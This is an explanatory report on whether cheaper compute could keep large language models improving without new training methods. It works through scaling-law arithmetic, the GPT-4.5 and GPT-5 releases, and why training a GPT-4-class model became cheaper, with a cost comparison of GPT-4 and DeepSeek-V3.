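# Whether falling compute costs can keep large language models improving once algorithmic innovation stops

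## The question and the three sources of LLM progress

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The rapid improvement of LLMs over the past several years has three sources: chips became cheaper per calculation, developers spent far more on them, and researchers found better training methods.

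Suppose researchers stopped finding better methods. Chips would presumably keep getting cheaper for a while, so a given budget would buy more computation each year. Would that be enough to keep LLMs improving, and how quickly? (*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines the reverse question of whether LLMs could keep improving if computing power stayed at its current level.) The answer depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, so it helps to understand first what training a model involves.

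### Training, and how to count it

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Three English words make about four tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains in more detail this procedure, called deep learning, and the transformer, the network design behind most leading models. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the size of the English Wikipedia.

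That long first phase is called pre-training. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once people are using the model, each answer also takes computation, called inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

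The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model. For pre-training there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the 6. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Learning from the token takes four more, two to work out how each weight should change and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same split of two and four. A finished model that only answers questions skips the learning and needs about two FLOP per parameter per token.

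By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card of a kind many AI researchers use, performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full capacity, according to Our World in Data, so one card would need roughly 1,100 years. The rule is approximate and leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, the rule counts only the parameters each token passes through.

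### How the three sources multiply

The rule gives a number of FLOP, but it doesn't give the price of a FLOP, the developer's budget, or the quality of the resulting model. Each of the three sources of progress affects one of these. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives rough estimates of their growth: compute per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year, investment in hardware about 2.5×, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3×.

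Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a training run when a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP (an illustrative round number), for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the budget is $25 million, so the run can use 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, researchers have found methods that need only a third of the compute to reach any given performance. The new run therefore performs as well as one using about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the old methods, or 11.25 times the original compute.

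That last figure is effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains the idea with a graph of a model's capability against its training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, because the same capability now takes fewer FLOP. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, measured from a base year. This assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs by the same factor, which may well be false.

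Without the better methods, the developer in the example has 3.75 times as much effective compute after a year instead of 11.25 times. If the budget also stays flat, effective compute grows 1.5 times.

The chip figure is probably the most reliable of these rates, though Our World in Data reports that computing speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, which is closer to 1.3× a year. The figure for methods is the least reliable. Error bars across the studies Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The essay's best guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

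The three sources are not independent. Another essay from Epoch AI argues that better methods have encouraged spending by raising the performance developers can expect from a large training run. If that is right, a halt in new methods could also slow the growth of budgets, and progress would depend even more on cheaper chips.

### The optimistic argument and the objection to it

The hopeful view of such a halt goes roughly as follows.

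1. New ideas for training LLMs may run out.
2. Training data is finite, so it may run short as well.
3. Compute is the exception, because it keeps getting cheaper.
4. The fall can be very fast: training a GPT-4-class model (one that matches the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks) became far cheaper within about a year.
5. So developers will be able to afford more and more compute, and LLMs will keep improving without new ideas.

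Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known public version of premises 2 and 3 at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. The Decoder reported him as saying that computing power keeps growing while data does not, since "we have but one internet". He credited the growth to better hardware, larger data centres and algorithms, but the argument here cannot rely on algorithmic improvements. The long-term record also supports premise 3. The economist William Nordhaus, whose work Epoch AI cites, found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, or nearly 1.6× a year on average.

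Cheaper compute will keep improving models only if adding compute still helps when the method stays the same, a premise that is usually left unstated. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, are good evidence for this premise, but the main objection also comes from them.

Each equal step of improvement seems to require multiplying compute by the same factor, as the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so each perceptible leap took around 70 times as much compute as the one before. Another leap at the same ratio would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the one after that about 10²⁹. Ord points out that in computer science, needing exponentially more resources to make linear gains usually means that a problem is intractable,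 or at least that it is with the current approach.

If training compute grows fast enough, falling prices do little to contain the cost. In 2022, *AI and Compute*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, extended the growth trend in training compute to estimate when a single cutting-edge model would cost more than the entire GDP of the United States. With constant compute prices, the date was June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, it moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Training budgets did not follow that trend. But the calculation concerns whether developers could keep up the historical pace, and the optimistic argument can hold even if growth is slower.

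Diminishing returns to compute are compatible with steady progress. If multiplying compute by a fixed factor improves a model by a fixed step, and the price of compute falls by a fixed percentage each year, then the compute a constant budget buys grows by the same factor each year, and the model improves by the same step each year. The speed of progress then depends on how fast the price falls, and it could be a good deal lower than people are used to.

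Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, formalizes this by separating the computation a scaling law calls for from the power, time and hardware needed to supply it. Steady progress requires the efficiency of supply to double repeatedly. If yearly resources and efficiency both stay constant, total compute grows only linearly, and each year adds a smaller fraction to the total than the year before.

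Ord restated his view in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that the gains from scaling are time-limited because they come from exponentially increasing inputs, which can't increase forever. This seems clearly right about budgets, which are limited by the size of the economy. But when the price of compute falls, developers can buy more each year without spending more. How long the price can keep falling depends on chip engineering, where progress might stop before or after investors lose patience.

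All of this assumes that returns are logarithmic, which depends on what one measures. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute leads to linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

### Both halves in one essay

*Three Observations*, a short essay published in February 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contains both the optimistic argument and the objection to it. Its first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (Altman, 2025), chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. By that formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, a point Ord makes as an objection. The second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, Altman says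 the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He contrasts this with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months.

The second observation is about the price of using a fixed level of AI. A user can get last year's quality for a tenth of the money, but we can't infer from that alone what it costs to train something better. The two observations together therefore don't imply that intelligence will climb by one tenfold step a year for free. A doubling every 18 months is about 1.6× a year, so if chips improved at that rate, a factor of about six in the yearly tenfold fall must have come from somewhere else, such as better methods, smaller models or thinner profit margins.

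The essay rests its case for continued progress on growing investment, not on cheap compute. Its third observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and Altman concludes from this that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Ord similarly allows, in Forethought's essay, that financial returns might scale well with resources even where technical measures of quality scale badly. This argument about investment may be right, but it's a different claim from the one about falling costs.

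### Two ways for compute to get cheaper

"Compute gets cheaper" can mean that the price of a FLOP falls: chipmakers produce better chips, so the same training run costs less. It can also mean that a given result takes fewer FLOP because someone has found a better way to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is an example of the second kind of saving, which doesn't depend on the price of a FLOP. According to Epoch AI, it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute that comparable models took.

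Cheaper compute and better methods both lower the cost of training a model. Suppose that training a model costs $100 million today. If the price per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.5 over the next year and better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of three, the cost falls to about $22 million. If methods don't improve, it falls to about $67 million. Once new methods stop arriving, developers can still use the existing ones, such as those used to train DeepSeek-V3, but only a lower price per FLOP can keep making training cheaper.

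This is a problem for the optimistic argument as it stands. Premise 3 requires the price of a FLOP to keep falling. The cheap GPT-4-class model in premise 4 supports premise 3 only to the extent that the saving came from cheaper FLOP, and that saving came within about a year, much faster than the price of a FLOP has ever fallen on the figures above.

### What a freeze on methods leaves in place

Here, "no new ideas" means frozen methods, a condition in which no new training or inference methods appear but developers can run the existing ones at any scale. Pure scaling means improving models under this condition by using more compute, and more data where it is available. The assumption of frozen methods is artificial and almost certainly too pessimistic as a forecast, but it isolates the contribution of cheaper compute.

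The existing methods include reasoning and reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models were a new method when they appeared, so Epoch AI counts them as software progress. Letting such a model think for ten times as long, or giving it ten times as much reinforcement learning by a known recipe, only adds compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A freeze that allowed only bigger pre-training runs would therefore exclude the part of the field that has lately advanced fastest. Returns from these methods also diminish. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising smoothly with both training compute and thinking time, but the compute axis is logarithmic, as Forethought's essay points out.

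This report assumes that once algorithmic innovation stops, developers can still train on more text of the usual kind and more synthetic text made with known methods. New ways of filtering or generating data are excluded because they count as algorithmic innovation. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

The boundary is least clear near the hardware. Lu divides the efficiency of supplying compute into silicon, numerical precision, model architecture, and the systems software that keeps chips busy. Silicon can keep improving after algorithmic innovation stops, but model architecture can't. Lower precision is harder to classify because it lets a chip perform more operations per second, but training with less precise numbers without spoiling the model takes research. Chipmakers' speed figures depend on the number format they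 assume, so some of the apparent fall in price per FLOP comes from a change of method.

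## What more compute buys when the training method stays the same

Researchers use a language model's loss to measure how well it predicts text. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average this over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% on geometric average.

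Most work on how the loss depends on scale goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the loss followed a power law, falling by a fixed percentage each time compute rose by a given factor. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, though they noted that the loss must eventually level off above zero.

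### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that much later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
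- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink.

The reducible loss is L − E, the part that more scale can remove.

A developer with a fixed compute budget C can't choose N and D freely, since C ≈ 6ND. A bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

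αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so at the best split the two extra losses stay in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula leaves a law in compute alone:

L − E = K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β)

K stands for the combined constants. Since α and β are similar, parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase in compute, and for two years developers trained models that were too large for their data.

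### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, κ is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/κ), or about 90, times as much compute.

That figure is sensitive to the exponents, and the published exponents contain an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit using 240 data points reconstructed from the colours of a published chart, and got different constants. The difference came partly from rounding and partly from the original fitting program, which the original team confirmed had stopped before it reached the best answer.

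| Fit | α | β | κ | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91× | 30% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 88× | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 49× | 34% |

The re-fit is probably the better guide. Under the original constants, a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their other two methods supported. The re-fitted constants also give about 20. They are still uncertain. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error (0.02) changes the 49 to roughly 40 or 60.

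GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took around 70 times the compute of the model before. On the fitted curve, halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 91 times the compute, so one GPT generation of extra compute roughly halves it. The GPT models also changed in other ways, so this estimate covers only the effect of the added compute. By the re-fit, one halving also takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens. If the tokens run out, B/D^β stops shrinking and adds to the loss that more parameters cannot remove.

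### Why some exponents look much smaller

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.050 for compute, about a third of the values in the table. Taken at face value, this means that halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Most of the gap between a million and 50 arises because they fitted the whole loss, without subtracting E.

If the law with a floor is correct, 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by κ%, but lowers the whole loss L by only κ × (L − E)/L percent, because the floor E doesn't change. For a small model with a loss of 2.8 and a floor of 1.8, the reducible share is 36%, so a κ of 0.178 gives an apparent exponent of about 0.064. For a model like Chinchilla, the reducible share is only about 8%, and the apparent exponent drops to 0.014.

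Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, checked this explanation by simulation. They used the formula with a floor to generate training curves for 20 models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had studied, then fitted a power law without a floor to the result. They got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 they took as Kaplan's figure. Part of the remaining difference from κ arose because Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the parameters that translate tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the total in small models.

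If the irreducible loss E is about 1.8, no amount of compute would halve the total loss of a current model. The model can still improve only by lowering the reducible part, which is the loss above E.

Nobody can measure the floor, E, directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of floor among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice affects the fitted exponent. They trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted the same runs several times, each time allowing a different maximum for the floor. The exponent was 0.048 with a floor near zero and 0.074 with a floor of 1.05. With the second fit, halving the loss above the floor would take about 12,000 times the compute, so the range of 49 to 91 holds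 only if the floor is as high as 1.7 or 1.8.

A fit with a smaller exponent can still predict more improvement if its floor is lower, because there is more loss left to remove. Both fits put the loss of the largest run at about 2.49. With a thousand times more compute, the fit with the larger exponent gives a loss of about 1.92, and the fit with the smaller exponent gives about 1.79. We can therefore learn very little about how well a method scales from its exponent without also knowing the floor.

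The form of the equation is also uncertain. Ferbach and colleagues get a closer fit by adding two power laws, a steep one that dominates in small runs and a gradual one, with an exponent of about 0.03, that dominates in larger runs. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the simple sum in Hoffmann's formula with one in which model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to bigger models by about two thirds, but it barely helped with the most distant extrapolations. Frontier models lie far beyond nearly all of the runs behind these fits, so it seems reasonable to trust the general shape, in which multiplying compute by a given factor removes a similar fraction of the loss that can still be removed, and to treat any particular multiplier as rough.

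### *The Scaling Paradox* and two replies

In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord takes these same curves as evidence that LLMs scale badly. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that linear gains require exponentially more compute.

Both axes of the charts from Kaplan and colleagues are logarithmic, which makes it harder to see how much more compute each improvement takes. Ord points out that the horizontal axes cover many orders of magnitude while the vertical ones cover about half of one. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, the exponent of 0.050 means that compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. This growth is polynomial, which computer scientists often call tractable, partly because the powers they meet are rarely above three.

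Ord adds that the curve from Hoffmann and colleagues bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and he concludes that the true scaling is even worse than a power law. This seems only half right, because a constant floor under the loss would produce such a bend even if the reducible part followed a perfect power law. Ord's 20th power understates the compute needed to lower the total loss, which can't fall below the floor, but it greatly overstates the compute needed to lower the reducible part if the floor is near 1.8.

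His remark about better methods matters more for a freeze. Algorithmic progress had been dividing the compute needed for a given result by about three each year, but he thinks this only lowers the constant in front and doesn't change the shape of the curve. Ferbach and colleagues' comparison of five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, is consistent with this view. Their new optimizer saved up to 40% of the compute, but in the gradual regime all five had almost the same exponent, 0.029 or 0.030. If this holds generally, freezing the methods would end the yearly reduction in compute but wouldn't make the returns to compute any worse.

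One reply to Ord is that a small fall in loss can mean a large gain in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts that the two models' losses differ by only 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the constants used. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

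A tiny drop in the loss can reflect a big improvement on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. Small differences also add up over long passages. If the loss is lower by 0.03 per token, the model assigns the actual text of a 1,000-token passage about ten trillion times the probability.

The comparison shows only how loss relates to ability. Chinchilla got its advantage by dividing the same compute better, which was itself a new method at the time. By the re-fitted formula, a well-divided run could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. The logarithm also remains when ability is measured instead of loss. OpenAI's chart for o1 plots accuracy, and it too is straight only against a logarithmic compute axis. The reply therefore implies that each step of progress is more valuable, but not that it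 takes less compute. Ord largely accepts this.

The other reply is that a steady fall in price delivers exponential growth in compute on a constant budget, and the scaling law shows how much that growth is worth. Let compute per dollar grow by a factor g each year. After t years the same budget buys C₀·g^t, and the law becomes

L − E = K·C₀^(−κ)·g^(−κt)

The reducible loss then shrinks by a constant percentage each year, which is 6 to 7% if g is 1.5. Ord's argument doesn't rule this out. But the growth in training compute that his essay cites, about fourfold a year, came mainly from developers spending more.

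The two sides therefore agree about most of the mathematics, including that each further step multiplies the compute needed. They disagree about how quickly compute can multiply and for how long. Scaling laws cannot settle that disagreement because they do not include prices or dates.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on February 27, 2025, is the nearest thing to a public test of scaling up pre-training. The newsletter writer tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4 took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and GPT-4.5 about ten times as much. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, also described the aim as "another 10x jump". No single cluster had enough chips available, so OpenAI spread the training run over several.

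Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5 as "widely seen as disappointing" and cites an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. The launch video showed it performing slightly better than GPT-4o but worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. A month and a half after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

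By the formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is only a little over half of the 70-fold step between earlier GPT generations. Anyone who hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 expected more than the scaling laws predicted. GPT-4.5 landed on or slightly above the trend that tmychow extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models.

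GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern because it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the arrival of reasoning models. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. The new techniques let them scale up post-training, and tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In a rough illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

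OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought this would have needed more experiments, more post-training data and more time than the company had under competitive pressure to release something. The saving in compute applied only to the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the whole budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

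We can't learn much about pure scaling from either model. Users compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and reasoning models, which benefited from two years of better methods, but the relevant comparison was with the original GPT-4. A model can follow the scaling law exactly and still look bad next to models that improved by other means. GPT-4.5's gains over the original GPT-4 are also weak evidence for scaling. OpenAI had surely learned something about training in between, so the gains didn't come from compute alone, and the compute figures are outside estimates.

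GPT-5 shows that spending the next dollar on a new method gave a better return than spending it on more pre-training. It doesn't show that more pre-training gives no return, and if methods stopped improving, no newer method would compete with pre-training for that money. xAI's Grok 4 is also an ambiguous case. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any previous model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements.

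Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 did. By the formula, tripling compute removes at most 18% of the reducible loss. Most of the progress over that period must therefore have come from sources other than added training compute, so it isn't evidence that compute alone would have produced it.

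### Whether another hundredfold would be enough

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling at OpenAI and now runs a research company, Safe Superintelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling that began in 2020 was over, and that the field would return to an age of research like that of 2012 to 2020. He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what the models can do.

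Sutskever's claim is weaker than the headlines about the end of scaling suggested. The Decoder reported that he later clarified that current methods will keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing. He wants models that learn more efficiently, as people do. By the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute would remove a little over half of the reducible loss, about as much as the step from one GPT generation to the next. Sutskever could accept that estimate and still doubt whether predicting text that much better would bring the kind of change it brought in 2020 or 2023, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to the loss. He also leads a company whose whole strategy is research, so he has a stake in this view.

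OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 as "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm", and its system architect was already discussing what a further tenfold increase would require. Bob McGrew, formerly the company's chief research officer, wrote in a post that Transformer quotes that "pre-training isn't dead". He expected it to become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out and reasoning showed the same logarithmic returns. If he is right, developers will then go back to larger pre-training runs, and what they get for their money will depend heavily on the price of compute at that point.

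## Why training a GPT-4-class model became cheaper

On a like-for-like basis, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model fell about eightfold, and cheaper chips explain only a small part of that. Premise 4 of the optimistic argument holds that the cost fell sharply within about a year. This claim is usually supported by comparing the more than $100 million OpenAI spent on GPT-4 with the less than $6 million DeepSeek spent on DeepSeek-V3, a fall of at least 18 times. The two figures count different things, and the training runs were more than two years apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and DeepSeek trained V3 near the end of 2024.

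### What GPT-4 cost

The $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, who was asked at an MIT event in 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost that much. He said it had cost more but didn't elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Fortune (2024) noted that the figure was vague. He may have meant only the final training run, or also the experiments, failed attempts and salaries that came before it.

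Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, arrived at a much lower figure of $40 million. They counted only the final run, and only its electricity and the value the hardware lost while the run was going on. A developer can use its chips again afterwards, so charging their full price to one model would overstate what that model cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, which gives

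hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous rate that corresponds to a 28% annual loss. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that the run took 90 to 100 days. Starting from the purchase price, the hardware would have lost roughly $67 million in value over that time. The chips had been on sale for some time before OpenAI began the run, and the value they had already lost probably explains most of the gap between $67 million and $40 million.

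When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, their cost estimates for frontier models were about twice as high on average. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final training run would cost about $60 million under a long contract, and that creating GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars in total. LongPort (2023), a trading platform that carries financial news, reported a leaked estimate of $63 million for training on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

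Altman's figure and the one from Cottier and colleagues could both be right. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. If the final run cost $40 million and the whole project used two and a half times as much compute, OpenAI would have spent $100 million on compute alone. In the four models Cottier and colleagues studied most closely, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost.

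DeepSeek's figure covers much less. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million, and it explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. The fair comparison is therefore with the cost of renting chips for GPT-4's final training run.

### The same run on newer chips

Take a fixed reference run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. Suppose that the chips achieve 40% utilisation, meaning that they do 40% of the useful calculations they could do at full speed. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the run takes

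2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 45 million A100-hours

At $1 an hour, 45 million chip-hours cost $45 million. The leaked estimate implies a slightly higher rent, since 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days use 54 to 60 million chip-hours.

Nvidia's next chip, the H100, can perform about 989 trillion such operations a second. At the same utilisation, the run takes 14 million H100-hours. In its estimates of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI takes $2 an hour as the general trend for renting an H100, so the run would cost $28 million. The H100 does 3.2 times as much work as the older chip for twice the rent, so moving the run to H100s cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.6.

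The saving from newer chips depends on rental prices. If H100s cost $3 an hour, the high end of Epoch AI's range, the run would cost $42 million and the newer chips would save almost nothing. At $1.50 an hour, the low end, it would cost $21 million.

### Where the rest of DeepSeek-V3's saving came from

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule the training took 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the reference run. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

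| | Reference run on A100s | Reference run on H100s | DeepSeek-V3 on H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilisation (16-bit peak) | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| Chip-hours | 45 million | 14 million | 2.8 million |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Cost | $45 million | $28 million | $5.6 million |

The fall from $45 million to $5.6 million is the product of three factors:

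8 ≈ 1.6 (chips and rents) × 6.1 (fewer FLOP) × 0.83 (lower utilisation)

Chips and rents account for about a fifth of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. The reduction in FLOP would have cut the cost sixfold even if OpenAI's A100s had remained the best chips available.

V3 took less compute to train than GPT-4 because it used fewer parameters per token, even though it trained on slightly more text. If GPT-4 trained on almost 13 trillion tokens, as Our World in Data reports, then its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute implies that it used roughly 260 billion parameters per token, about seven times as many as V3.

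Most of DeepSeek's savings came from its mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many small blocks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores, along with some shared experts that process every token. Some experts can receive too many tokens while others go unused. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score, but only for choosing experts. After every training step, the program lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

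OpenAI had probably used a mixture of experts as well. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) describes GPT-4 as having more than a trillion parameters but not using all of them for every token. DeepSeek made this existing idea work while using a much smaller share of the parameters for each token, which is still algorithmic progress.

DeepSeek's other innovations got more work out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data. The 33% utilisation already includes these improvements, so the slower links between chips would have slowed training more without them.

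DeepSeek's reported training hours for V3 look plausible, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges that some people have doubted the company's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. On this evidence, V3 follows the known scaling laws, and its design is enough to explain its low cost.

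V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Cheaper chips explain almost none of that gap, because the two models were trained within months of each other on the same generation of hardware. Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, five months before V3, and trained it on H100s. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, it took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3.

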